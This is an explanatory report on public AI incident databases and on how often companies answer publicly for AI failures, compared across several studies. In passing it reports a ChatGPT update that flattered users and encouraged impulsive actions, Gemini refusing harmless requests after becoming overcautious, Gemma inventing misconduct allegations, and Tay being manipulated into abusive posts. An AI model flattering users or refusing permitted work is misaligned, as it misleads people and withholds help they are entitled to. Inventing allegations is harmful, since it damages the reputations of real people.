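# Who responds when deployed AI systems fail: the evidence from public incident databases

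## What are AI incident databases, and what do they record about the response?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. One record describes a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping centre, and another describes a law firm whose court motion contained AI-generated errors. Most of the underlying evidence is news coverage. The best-known general collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Researchers use these collections to count and classify harms, and some now also use them to study whether the company behind a failed system responded publicly, who repaired the damage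 and how long that took. None of the three collections was created to study responses, and this affects what their records contain.

### The aviation model

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, traces the AIID to late 2018. The aviation and nuclear power industries systematically recorded their failures so that engineers could learn from them, but AI companies had no such record and were repeating one another's mistakes. McGregor set out to build one, first with help from the Partnership on AI and later through the Responsible AI Collaborative, which now maintains the database.

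Aviation separates accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database (AIID), gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns crew members. The US Federal Aviation Administration's database holds flight log data and the findings of experts who investigated afterwards, examining human factors as well as the machinery. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The AIID's editors credit this self-examination with part of the improvement, which seems fair, though the figure does not separate the archive's effect from that of better equipment and training.

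The Partnership on AI's launch post for the AIID, *When AI Systems Fail*, cites a second model, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which catalogues more than 141,000 publicly known security flaws in software. The list's main purpose is to give each flaw one identifier that everybody can use, and the AIID's numbered incidents do the same for AI failures.

The AIID lacked investigators like aviation's from the start. The US National Transportation Safety Board collects aviation incidents, but no public body does comparable work for AI in general. McGregor attributes much of this to liability law. If a company writes down how its AI system hurt someone, a plaintiff's lawyer may later obtain the document. This danger became more vivid in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while some two thousand similar suits were pending. Governments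 face a related difficulty. They have long coordinated data on security flaws, which most people regard as a shared benefit, but data on harm can increase the liabilities of powerful firms. This is one informed insider's explanation and nobody has tested it, but it is consistent with companies mostly staying out of the project.

Editors therefore rely on media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. These sources often leave out how the system was configured or how many people it affected. Even the company may not know, because its logs may be inadequate or may have been destroyed, so an AIID record is closer to an indexed collection of press reports than to the findings of an investigation.

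### How an event becomes a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm and recognise it as a failure of AI. Evidence of it must survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. An event that fails at any stage is not recorded, and the missing events are far from a random sample.

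In the AIID, the last two stages depend on people. Anyone may submit a source. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to date, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors come across an article about a failure and send it in, though some run keyword alerts or search for cases. An editor then decides whether the source describes a new event or adds to one already on file. The AIID calls each source document a *report*. An *incident* is the editors' own short account of the event, to which they attach every relevant report. When a lawsuit or recall follows a crash, editors normally add it as another report on the same page.

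The current rules of the AI Incident Database (AIID) date from October 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event that allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so, and in which an AI system is implicated. Editors need a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not, because the safeguard worked. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is at most an "issue", the AIID's word for a danger that has not yet produced an event.

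The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI *hazard*, which the OECD's monitor labels separately. For example, the AIID records self-driving Uber cars running red lights without hitting anyone as an incident, but this would be a hazard under the OECD's wording.

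The monitor, which entered its first phase in 2023 according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, also works largely without editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of 2025. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then filter and label the articles individually, and the group takes the most common label. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title, summary and other details. Finally, the software compares each summary with the ten most similar entries in the monitor and uses a model to check whether any of them describe the same event.

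The monitor is set to add articles to an event for only four days, and the software writes the summary when the event first enters the monitor. Articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event. If a company announces a fix after three weeks, the record of the original failure will therefore probably omit it.

AIAAIC has the widest scope and the least formal definition. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of AI tools, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource. AIAAIC describes its subject as incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation", so it can include public disputes and cases involving fairly simple algorithms that the other two databases might not call AI. People curate the entries by hand, and the public can suggest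 new ones.

The databases' different methods affect their sizes. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID in 2026, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The OECD monitor's four-day window can split one event into several, and its filters let through trend stories that describe no single event, so having six times as many incidents does not mean it found six times as much harm.

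*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a better sense of the total by merging all three collections as they stood in early September 2026. The study checked each OECD record for real harm and for a contribution by an AI system, then grouped records of the same event, including later lawsuits and investigations. This left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The OECD figure is a third lower than the number the monitor had listed some months earlier, and the removal of duplicates and stories without a distinct harmful event presumably explains much of the drop. The AIID held between about 1,450 and 1,600 incidents during 2026, so by a rough estimate AIAAIC added more than 1,200 that the AIID lacked.

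The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AIID by type of risk, cause and severity of harm, so it adds no events to the total above. The team has spot-checked the labels but has not yet completed a systematic validation.

### One record, field by field

Atherton and McGregor illustrate their rules with a real case: the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. The record's title names the firm, the case and the fault. Below it, a neutral description of about 500 characters explains what happened, how AI was involved and who was harmed, and mentions any immediate response that matters. Other fields list the date, the parties and the systems, and the reports appear below them.

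The fields for the parties matter most to a study of accountability. The *developer* is the organisation or person that built the AI system or part of it, called the "provider" in EU law and some studies. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that uses the system and is accountable for its operation. Here the deployer is the law firm. The developer field may well stay empty, because the editors forbid guesses. Unless a source identifies the drafting tool, they do not allow anyone to infer its maker from the firm's client list or from which tools are popular. The harmed parties include the bankruptcy court and the participants in the case. A failed system's *responsible parties* are those alleged to have developed or deployed it, and the term implies no judgement about legal liability.

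In practice, the AIID's editors use "deployer" more loosely than this, applying it to anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, which can include scammers and hackers. Allmendinger and colleagues give an example in which hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, and the AIID listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers. The researchers therefore ignored the databases' labels and reassigned the roles under the EU's AI Act, which does not count a private user as a deployer. Nobody expects fraudsters to publish an explanation and an apology, so including them in a count of silent deployers will make organisations look more evasive than they are.

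The date field holds a single date, ideally that of the harmful event. Court filings are easy to date. The guide's example of good evidence is a document stating that an erroneous motion, apparently the same motion, reached the court on April 9, 2026. Other events are harder. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the faulty component came into use or when the harm ended. Editors who cannot date an event use the date of a lawsuit, failing that the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. Allmendinger and colleagues could find a start date for the harm in only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they analysed, and had to use the database's own date for the other 865.

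The standard form in the AIID's current guide has no field for the date a problem ended. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) listed an ending date among the database's fields. An editor may record the date of a correction or sanction in an optional free-text note. Researchers who want to know how long a fix took must usually work this out from the attached reports, whose publication dates show when the news appeared, not necessarily when the fix was made.

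### What the AIID calls a response

Since December 2022, the AIID has also had a form on which the organisations involved in an incident can give their own account of it. According to *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022), computer security firms had established ways of reporting attacks on themselves so that others could prepare, but AI had nothing similar, and the form was meant to fill that gap.

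The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* describes a response as a public, official reply from a company, organisation or individual allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. The editors expect it to cover four things:

1. what happened;
2. why it happened;
3. what the organisation has done, or will do, to remedy the incident;
4. what it has done, or will do, to prevent a repeat.

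The editors' own examples show how hard the fourth item is to obtain. On July 7, 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. In its reply, Knightscope stressed that its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident and described their nearly 30 sensors. It also gave its view of the collision, apologised and explained how it would make amends with the people involved. The AIID's editors accepted this as a response but found little in it about preventing another collision. Facebook's statement about removing a network of fake accounts with AI-generated profile photos also lacked details on prevention. Facebook had not deployed the system that generated the photos, but the editors counted its statement because a platform has a duty to protect its users, so even the original definition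 of a response was somewhat loose.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) definition of an incident response became much wider in October 2026. Atherton and McGregor now define it as any concrete action taken because of the event, whether by a regulator, a court, an insurer or even the harmed party. Switching off a system counts, as does a fine, a refund or a new training requirement. This makes the database more useful for tracing consequences, but two studies can now both count "AIID responses" and measure different things. For example, a court's sanction against a company that stayed silent counts only under the new definition. The narrower notion of an *official response* is more useful for studying whether companies answer for their failures. An official response is a public statement that the responsible party issues on its own initiative and that directly acknowledges the incident.

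### Which fields the three databases have

For research on accountability, every record would ideally include the response, the date of the fix, the person or team inside the organisation who owned the system, and how the failure became known. The table compares these four items with the fields described in the databases' own documents and in published summaries.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
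|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Yes, as entries attached to an incident; sometimes also in the description | None named | None named |
| Date of fix | No field; optional editor's note | None named | None named |
| Internal owner | No field; the parties are mostly organisations | None named | None named |
| Route of disclosure | No field; the attached reports give clues | None named; entries rest on public sources | None named; entries start from news articles |

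The AIAAIC column is the least certain. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) summarises AIAAIC's coding under broad headings (risk, harm, sector, system and governance), and one of these could include a more specific field. An older AIAAIC description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, lists filters for "transparency type" and for impacts, the second open only to paying members. Neither filter obviously records what the company did next. There is less doubt about the OECD monitor, because a summary written within days of the event could hardly include a later fix, whatever its fields were called.

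The AIID is thus the only one of the three with a documented place for a response. It is much smaller than the OECD monitor, which accounts for about two thirds of the 9,001 merged incidents. For most recorded incidents, readers therefore have to look for the company's reaction in the news articles or elsewhere. Combining the sources is also awkward. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists differences in structure and level of detail among the obstacles to comparing incidents across sectors and regions.

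Kumar and colleagues' registry is more detailed but covers only AI agents, which act through software tools with authority that a user has delegated to them. It holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. It has a field for remediation, meaning action that stops a failure or keeps it from recurring. Each record also has one of four labels for how the event surfaced, such as an attack observed in the wild or a researcher's disclosure of a vulnerability, but none of the labels separates a company's own admission from a journalist's discovery. Another field covers whether the safeguards around the agent held, but for 390 of the 487 records this could not be determined from public sources.

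## How often do the responsible companies answer in public?

Companies rarely publish their own accounts of AI failures, but they comment on them fairly often, usually under pressure from reporters, lawyers or the public. The evidence comes mainly from two 2025 studies, one of the AIID and one of AIAAIC. A response was on file for 5% of incidents in the AIID, while the responsible party had made a public statement in 51% of those in AIAAIC. Most of this gap is probably because the two teams counted different things.

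### The response tag in the AIID

For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the whole AIID on March 10, 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Each incident had one to 58 reports. They accepted that news stories contain little technical detail, but thought the stories might still show how people and organisations behave after a failure.

They first sorted all 962 incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then selected the incidents in which an AIID editor had tagged at least one report as a response, and read all 638 reports attached to those incidents. Finally, they compared similar incidents with and without responses, looking for circumstances that might explain the difference.

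AIID editors started using the tag in 2023, soon after the database introduced its response form. By March 2025 they had applied it to 163 reports, 3.4% of the total. These reports belonged to 48 of the 962 incidents, which gives the 5% figure. The researchers checked the 163 reports against the AIID's original definition of a response, and only five met it. At most five incidents, or about 0.5%, therefore had a tagged official response that fit the definition.

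The paper gives the total number of tagged reports as 64 in one place and 163 in another. The total must be 163, because the paper also states that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the definition. Five reports met it, which leaves 97% of 163 but would leave only 92% of 64.

Many of the 962 incidents entered the database before the tag existed, but this explains little of the low figure, since only 5.8% of the incidents added after the tag was introduced had a response.

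The editors' choice of what to tag matters more. In about 14 of the 48 incidents (29%), nobody had identified either the developer or the deployer, so there was no known company to answer. The tagged reports in these cases describe what other people did. For example, after AI-generated nude images of students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, the editors tagged 21 reports about how parents, the school, the police and lawmakers responded. Without these 14 incidents, the 5% falls to about 3.5%, and some of the remaining tags also concern people other than the responsible party.

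The number of tagged reports also depends heavily on press coverage. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. The AI Incident Database has 35 reports on this under *Incident 645*, and 28 of them carry the response tag, about a sixth of all the tagged reports in the study. Google wrote only one of the 28. The rest are mostly news stories about Google's apology or its decision to suspend the feature. The editors also applied the tag inconsistently. An Associated Press story about the suspension has no tag, but *Fast Company*'s reprint of it does.

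When Schwartz announced the AIID's response form, the plan included praising companies on the website if they used it. But as far as Richards and colleagues could tell, no developer or deployer had submitted any of the tagged responses directly. The five official ones reached the database because someone else found them.

### Statements in the AIAAIC Repository

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked more broadly at what anyone does after an AI system has caused harm. They took all 1,060 complete entries submitted to AIAAIC before December 2024. Three researchers read the summaries, consulted the linked news articles when needed, and recorded who had done what. They found 671 incidents with some tangible result beyond words, such as a refund or a consequential investigation. They used a random sample of 200 of these to develop a list of ten kinds of action.

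One of the ten is "perpetrators' communication", which the study defines as public statements by the party responsible for the harm, such as denials, justifications and apologies. The other nine range from public outcry to changes in the law.

Searching 1,060 incidents by hand for all ten kinds of action was impractical, so the team used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. For each incident, the researchers collected the AIAAIC summary and the text of the linked articles. The model first extracted pairs of actors and actions, such as a regulator and the fine it imposed. It then labelled each kind of action as present or absent, and gave the actor and the supporting passage. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix instructs the model to include only what is explicit in the text.

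To check the results, three people coded a sample of 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of action. They agreed with one another on 93% of the actions, and the model agreed with them on 87%. For statements by the responsible party, the model was right in 17 of the 20 cases. Twenty cases is a small sample, but an error rate of about 15% could not explain the difference between 5% and 51%.

The model found a statement in 541 incidents. AI corporations, the study's term for companies that develop, deploy or commercialise AI systems, made statements in 489 of them. "End-users", the people or organisations that had caused harm by using a system, made statements in 76. Both groups must have made statements in at least 24 incidents, because the two figures add up to 565. A deployer could fall into either group, so the 489 cannot be treated as a count of incidents in which developers responded.

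The companies that respond differ greatly in what they concede. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline acknowledged the problem and promised to update the system. Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash that involved its automated driving system, released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Moodbeam, a start-up that critics accused of emotional surveillance at work, defended its product as a way to support remote staff.

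Each of these counts once towards the 541. Xiao and colleagues give no separate totals for apologies, justifications and denials, so readers cannot tell from the figure how often a company accepted fault. They observe that the statements were typically reactions to media scrutiny, legal threats or public backlash, and that many served to protect the company's reputation.

### Why 5% and 51% can both be right

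An AIID incident counted towards the 5% only if an editor had noticed a reaction in a report and tagged it. An AIAAIC incident counted towards the 51% if the model found any statement by the responsible party, including a flat denial, in the summary or the linked articles. Reporters routinely ask a company for comment before they publish. One printed sentence from the company is enough for an incident to count towards the 51%, but an AIID editor might easily leave it untagged.

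| | AIID study | AIAAIC study |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 962, downloaded in March 2025 | 1,060, submitted before December 2024 |
| What counted | A report tagged as a response | Any public statement by the responsible party, including a denial |
| Who decided | AIID editors, from 2023 onwards | A language model, checked against human coders |
| Incidents that qualified | 48 (5%) | 541 (51%) |
| Narrower count | 5 official responses, so at most 5 incidents (0.5%) | 489 incidents with a statement by an AI company (46%) |

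The 5% figure is therefore a poor measure of corporate openness. It overstates how often companies responded officially, because nearly all of the tagged reports were something else, and it almost certainly understates how often they commented at all. The better figure for official responses is 0.5%, but this is a minimum, because Richards and colleagues looked for them only in incidents that had a tag, and a company may have posted a statement that no contributor submitted.

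The 51% is also ambiguous, because in the other 519 incidents some companies presumably refused to comment, while others may have issued statements that none of the linked articles mentioned. In some cases, nobody may have known whom to ask.

The two collections also contain different events. AIAAIC includes controversies over products that did what their makers intended, like Moodbeam's, and a company is probably more willing to defend such a product than to explain a malfunction. The AIID has many deepfake scams whose perpetrators nobody has identified. No study has yet applied both measures to the same incidents, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the different incidents and how much from the different definitions. A researcher could find out by searching the articles attached to a random sample of untagged AIID incidents for company comments. Judging by the untagged Associated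 Press story about Gemini, some articles would contain them.

### Replies to journalists and other outsiders

Richards and colleagues describe some of the tagged reports as indirect acknowledgements, in which a journalist or regulator obtained a comment from the responsible party. These comments often blamed a user or a third party.

For example, in late 2023 the website Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of authors Futurism could not identify. The picture of one of them, "Drew Ortiz", was on a website that sells AI-generated portraits, according to PBS. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, replied that it had licensed the articles from another company, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that humans had written and edited them all. Front Office Sports reported that the publisher conceded AdVon had used pseudonyms, and that the partnership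 ended.

The reply was quick and had a practical consequence, but it left the main accusation in dispute. In Futurism's *People Are Absolutely Roasting Sports Illustrated's Ridiculous Excuse for Its AI-Generated Writers* (2023), a source insisted that the content was "absolutely AI-generated". The Arena Group dismissed its chief executive a few weeks later. Morris (2023) reported that the announcement gave efficiency and revenue as the reasons and did not mention the AI affair, so it is unclear whether the dismissal was connected to it.

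This case also shows that official and indirect responses can be hard to tell apart. Richards and colleagues classed the Arena Group's reply as indirect, citing a news story that quoted a spokesperson. Futurism, however, reprinted a long statement that it said the publisher had issued. A company that sends the same text to every reporter who calls has in effect published it, so another team might have counted six official responses.

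Epic Systems, by contrast, placed part of the responsibility on its customers. Its software includes a model for predicting sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection. Investigators at the University of Michigan found that the model missed many cases and raised many false alarms. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's spokesperson responded that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

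Epic nevertheless changed the model. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) quoted an emailed statement in which the company described revisions meant to improve accuracy and make the alerts more useful to clinicians. Epic had begun work on the new version in February 2021. The AI Incident Database tags this story as a response, although it would fail the strict definition because the news came through a journalist rather than on the company's own initiative. The story still contains firmer evidence of remediation than some official responses, which can meet the strict definition while revealing very little.

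### What the official responses explained

The AIID's editors expected a response to cover four points, from what happened to how the organisation would prevent a repeat. Richards and colleagues discuss three official responses in their main text, and all three cover what happened better than they cover prevention.

The earliest case concerned Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson first sent an email on Thursday, March 24, blaming a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot. The official response came the next day, when Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

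In his post, Lee acknowledged the offensive tweets and confirmed that Tay was offline. He wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had overlooked, but he did not identify the vulnerability. He said little about prevention beyond a commitment to learn and improve.

Richards and colleagues also object to how Lee described the launch. Microsoft had tested Tay in user studies and wanted more people to try it, and Lee called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. Testing a product with progressively larger groups is reasonable, but that doesn't justify making all of Twitter the next group. The objection seems right, since Lee needed to explain the decision to take such a large step.

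Knightscope described the event in more detail after its robot collided with a toddler in July 2016. Six days later, it issued a press release that it called its first incident report (Knightscope, 2016). It identified the machine and gave the time as about 2:39 pm. According to the company, the child ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. He had a scrape on his leg and a bruise with minor swelling. The robot went back on patrol once the path was clear.

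The family disputed Knightscope's account. Security Sales & Integration's *K5 Security Robot on Shopping Mall Patrol Runs Over Child* quotes the boy's mother telling a television reporter that the robot hit her son's head and kept moving forward. His parents also said that it ran over his right foot, and that a security guard had told them the same robot had hurt another child days earlier. Knightscope's release stressed the robots' clean record. No independent investigator seems to have determined which account was correct.

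According to the release, the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert, and its motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle. The contact may have been too light to trigger them, or the robot may have failed to detect that it had hit a child. Knightscope discussed neither possibility and called the event a "freakish accident". Its only amends were an apology and an invitation to the family to visit its headquarters. On prevention, it made only a general commitment to continuous improvement, which supports the AI Incident Database editors' complaint about this response.

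Google's handling of the Gemini pictures comes closest to meeting all four expectations, provided one reads beyond its first statement. Google posted that statement on X on February 21, 2024. As quoted in a news story on the AI Incident Database, Google admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised to improve them immediately. It added that showing a wide range of people was generally good, but that Gemini was "missing the mark" here. The next day Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

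Richards and colleagues describe only the X statement, and note that it did not include an apology as such. Two days later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published a much fuller post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan apologised and gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than intended, and refused some harmless requests altogether.

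The post also said Google would remedy the problem by keeping the feature switched off until it had improved it significantly. To prevent a recurrence, Google planned "extensive testing" before the relaunch. Raghavan did not explain what the tests would cover or why the earlier ones had missed the problem. He also declined to promise that Gemini would never produce embarrassing or offensive results again, which was candid but left outsiders with nothing to check later.

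Richards and colleagues conclude that the official responses communicated nothing about what the companies were learning or would do differently. That conclusion is fair to Knightscope and nearly fair to Microsoft, but too harsh on Google, which named a design mistake in its second statement. Their broader complaint still holds, because an engineer at another company could not learn from any of the three companies' responses how to test for the same fault.

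The main text does not identify the other two official responses. An appendix lists two statements that are plausible candidates. One is a blog post about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had produced false answers in long conversations. In the other, a start-up tweeted ideas for better safeguards after people misused its technology to imitate celebrities' voices. If these are the missing two, some of the official responses did mention changes to safeguards.

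The companies also could hardly deny what had happened. Anyone could see Tay's tweets and Gemini's pictures, and a child had visibly been hurt. The official responses in the AIID are therefore mostly explanations of failures the public already knew about, and they don't show what a company does when only it knows about a failure.

### More recent company accounts

Both datasets end by March 2025, and at least one later account is much more informative. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

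OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company also admitted to errors of judgement. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other test results and early users' reactions were favourable. It had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

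OpenAI's account covers all four of the AIID's points, and its part on prevention improves most on the earlier responses. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numerical results looked good. Another developer could adopt the same rule, and an outsider could at least ask whether OpenAI had kept to it. However, OpenAI wrote the account itself and chose what to include.

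The record of Google's response to a failure of its Gemma model later that year is much thinner. Gemma had generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against the US senator Marsha Blackburn, who demanded accountability. Google then removed the model from AI Studio, one of its platforms, according to the OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025). The monitor's automatically written summary gives neither a technical cause nor a plan to prevent a repeat. The AIAAIC study's scheme would count the withdrawal as an action, separate from anything Google said about it.

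## Who else acts, and is the harm repaired?

The AIAAIC study found investigations in about a third of the failures, but compensation in only about one in sixteen. Regulators and courts do most of the investigating and punishing, while the companies make most of the reported repairs. It is unclear whether the low number of reported repairs means that companies mostly just talk, because outsiders cannot see every repair.

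Besides public statements, Xiao and colleagues counted nine kinds of action in their 1,060 incidents. The table shows how many incidents involved each action and who most often took it. Several kinds of actor could take the same action in one incident, so the figures in the last column can add up to more than the total.

| Action | Incidents | Share | Who most often took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators 220, media 77, AI companies 72 |
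| Legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users 84, advocacy groups 44, affected non-users 27, regulators 23 |
| Removal or recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies 97, government bodies 20, end-users 16 |
| Penalty | 114 | 11% | Regulators 101 |
| Design change | 112 | 11% | AI companies 109 |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public 70, affected users 28, advocacy groups 16 |
| Law or policy change | 79 | 7% | Regulators 54, AI companies 29 |
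| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies 53 |
| Discontinuation | 47 | 4% | AI companies 39 |

"Regulators" here includes courts and any government agency that investigates or imposes consequences. An affected non-user is someone harmed by a system they did not use, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

The language model that counted the actions identified some types more accurately than others. In the study's check against human coders, it was right in 19 of 20 incidents for lawsuits, penalties and changes of law or policy, but in only 16 for investigations, compensation and design changes. It was often worse at identifying who had acted, scoring only 65% for investigations. The broad order in the table is probably right, but a gap as small as the one between 121 removals and 112 design changes is not reliable evidence of which was more common.

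### Investigations, lawsuits and penalties

Regulators led most of the investigations, and they have the power to act on what they find. For example, Spain's data protection authority fined Plastic Forte after finding it had used facial recognition without proper consent. Journalists have to rely on others to act. After the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools, there was a public outcry, the government eventually investigated the messaging service Telegram, and the country banned possessing and viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes. But the Rikers Island jail in New York kept using the consultancy McKinsey's system for analysing violence there after the news organisation ProPublica exposed problems with it.

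Companies are known to have investigated in 72 incidents, a count that excludes any investigations outsiders never heard about. Even when an investigation is known, the public may learn little from it. For example, the chief executive of the design software company Figma started an internal review of an AI feature suspected of copying other people's designs, but Figma never fully disclosed the findings.

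The count of legal actions includes both lawsuits and formal letters threatening them. Affected users took legal action in 84 incidents, while advocacy groups and regulators together can account for at most 67. Yet in their discussion, Xiao and colleagues write that regulators and advocacy groups took legal action more often than the people directly affected, and they present this as evidence that affected people lack the resources and support to demand accountability. That may well be true, but these figures don't show it, because they don't count people who wanted to sue and could not afford to.

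The study also concludes that regulators' cases are far more likely than private ones to have concrete consequences. Its main example is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, which ended in a $5 billion fine and a 20-year consent order. The conclusion is plausible, but the study gives no success rates for either kind of case. Regulators can also choose cases they expect to win, so a higher success rate would not prove that they are better at holding companies to account.

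Almost all penalties came from regulators or courts, usually under existing laws, such as those on privacy, intellectual property or safety. Sweden's privacy authority, for instance, fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition system without authorisation. Employers sometimes impose penalties too. The German magazine *Die Aktuelle* fired its editor-in-chief after publishing a fake, AI-generated interview. The person harmed normally receives nothing from either kind of penalty.

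The rate of public outcry is only 9%, even though people usually submit incidents to AIAAIC because of some controversy. The rate is low partly because the researchers told the model to count protests, petitions and social media backlash, but not private complaints or ordinary critical news coverage.

### Repairs, reforms and the "remedy" figure

The study separates removals from discontinuations. In a removal or recall, the company withdraws harmful content or a faulty part but keeps the wider system. Tesla, for example, recalled about 50,000 vehicles and dropped an "Assertive" driving mode after regulators raised safety concerns. A discontinuation ends the product or feature altogether, as when FaceApp retired a "hot" filter that critics had called racist.

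A design change is meant to correct the underlying fault. LinkedIn, for example, added more diverse names to the data for a name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias. Changes like this come closest to remediation, but companies usually make them at their own discretion, with no outsider checking whether they worked.

Changes of law or policy range from major to minor. Taiwan amended its criminal code to cover creating and distributing deepfakes, and TikTok published its privacy policy in Dutch. Each counts once towards the 79, so the 7% figure is a poor measure of how much reform took place.

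Compensation is the only action on the list that directly pays the people harmed, and the amounts vary widely. The delivery company DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices, and a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. Some payments came without a court ruling, such as the $10.5 million in relief that General Information Services and a subsidiary provided after inaccurate background checks.

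Xiao and colleagues reported different figures for repair in their preprint and their published paper. In the preprint, 15% of incidents had some form of "remedy" and 28% some form of "reform", while in the published paper the figures were 25% and 20%. The counts for the individual actions did not change. The figures differ because the preprint's table listed removals and recalls under reform, while the published table lists them under remedy, where the preprint's text had already discussed them.

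The published figures are the ones to use, but the 25% for remedy covers fines, dismissals and recalls as well as redress, meaning something given to the people harmed, such as compensation or a corrected decision. The Swedish fine therefore counts as a remedy even if nobody whose face the police had searched for received anything. The 6% for compensation is much closer to the share of incidents in which victims received redress, but it is a little too narrow because corrected decisions, such as withdrawn accusations, have no separate category.

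Xiao and colleagues observe that AI companies made statements more than four times as often as they took actions like compensation, recalls or design changes. This is correct for each action taken separately, since companies made statements in 489 incidents and their most common repair, a design change, in 109. But companies may make different repairs in different incidents, so the repairs should also be counted together. The company counts for compensation, removal, discontinuation, design change and policy change add up to 327. Some incidents had several of these repairs, and the study does not report the overlap, so companies made at least one repair in somewhere between 109 and 327 incidents, or 10% to 31%. Statements were therefore between one and a half and four and a half times as common as repairs of any kind.

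### Did different kinds of actor work together?

Xiao and colleagues report that only 304 incidents (29%) involved any action taken by more than one kind of actor. They take this as a sign that responses are fragmented and uncoordinated.

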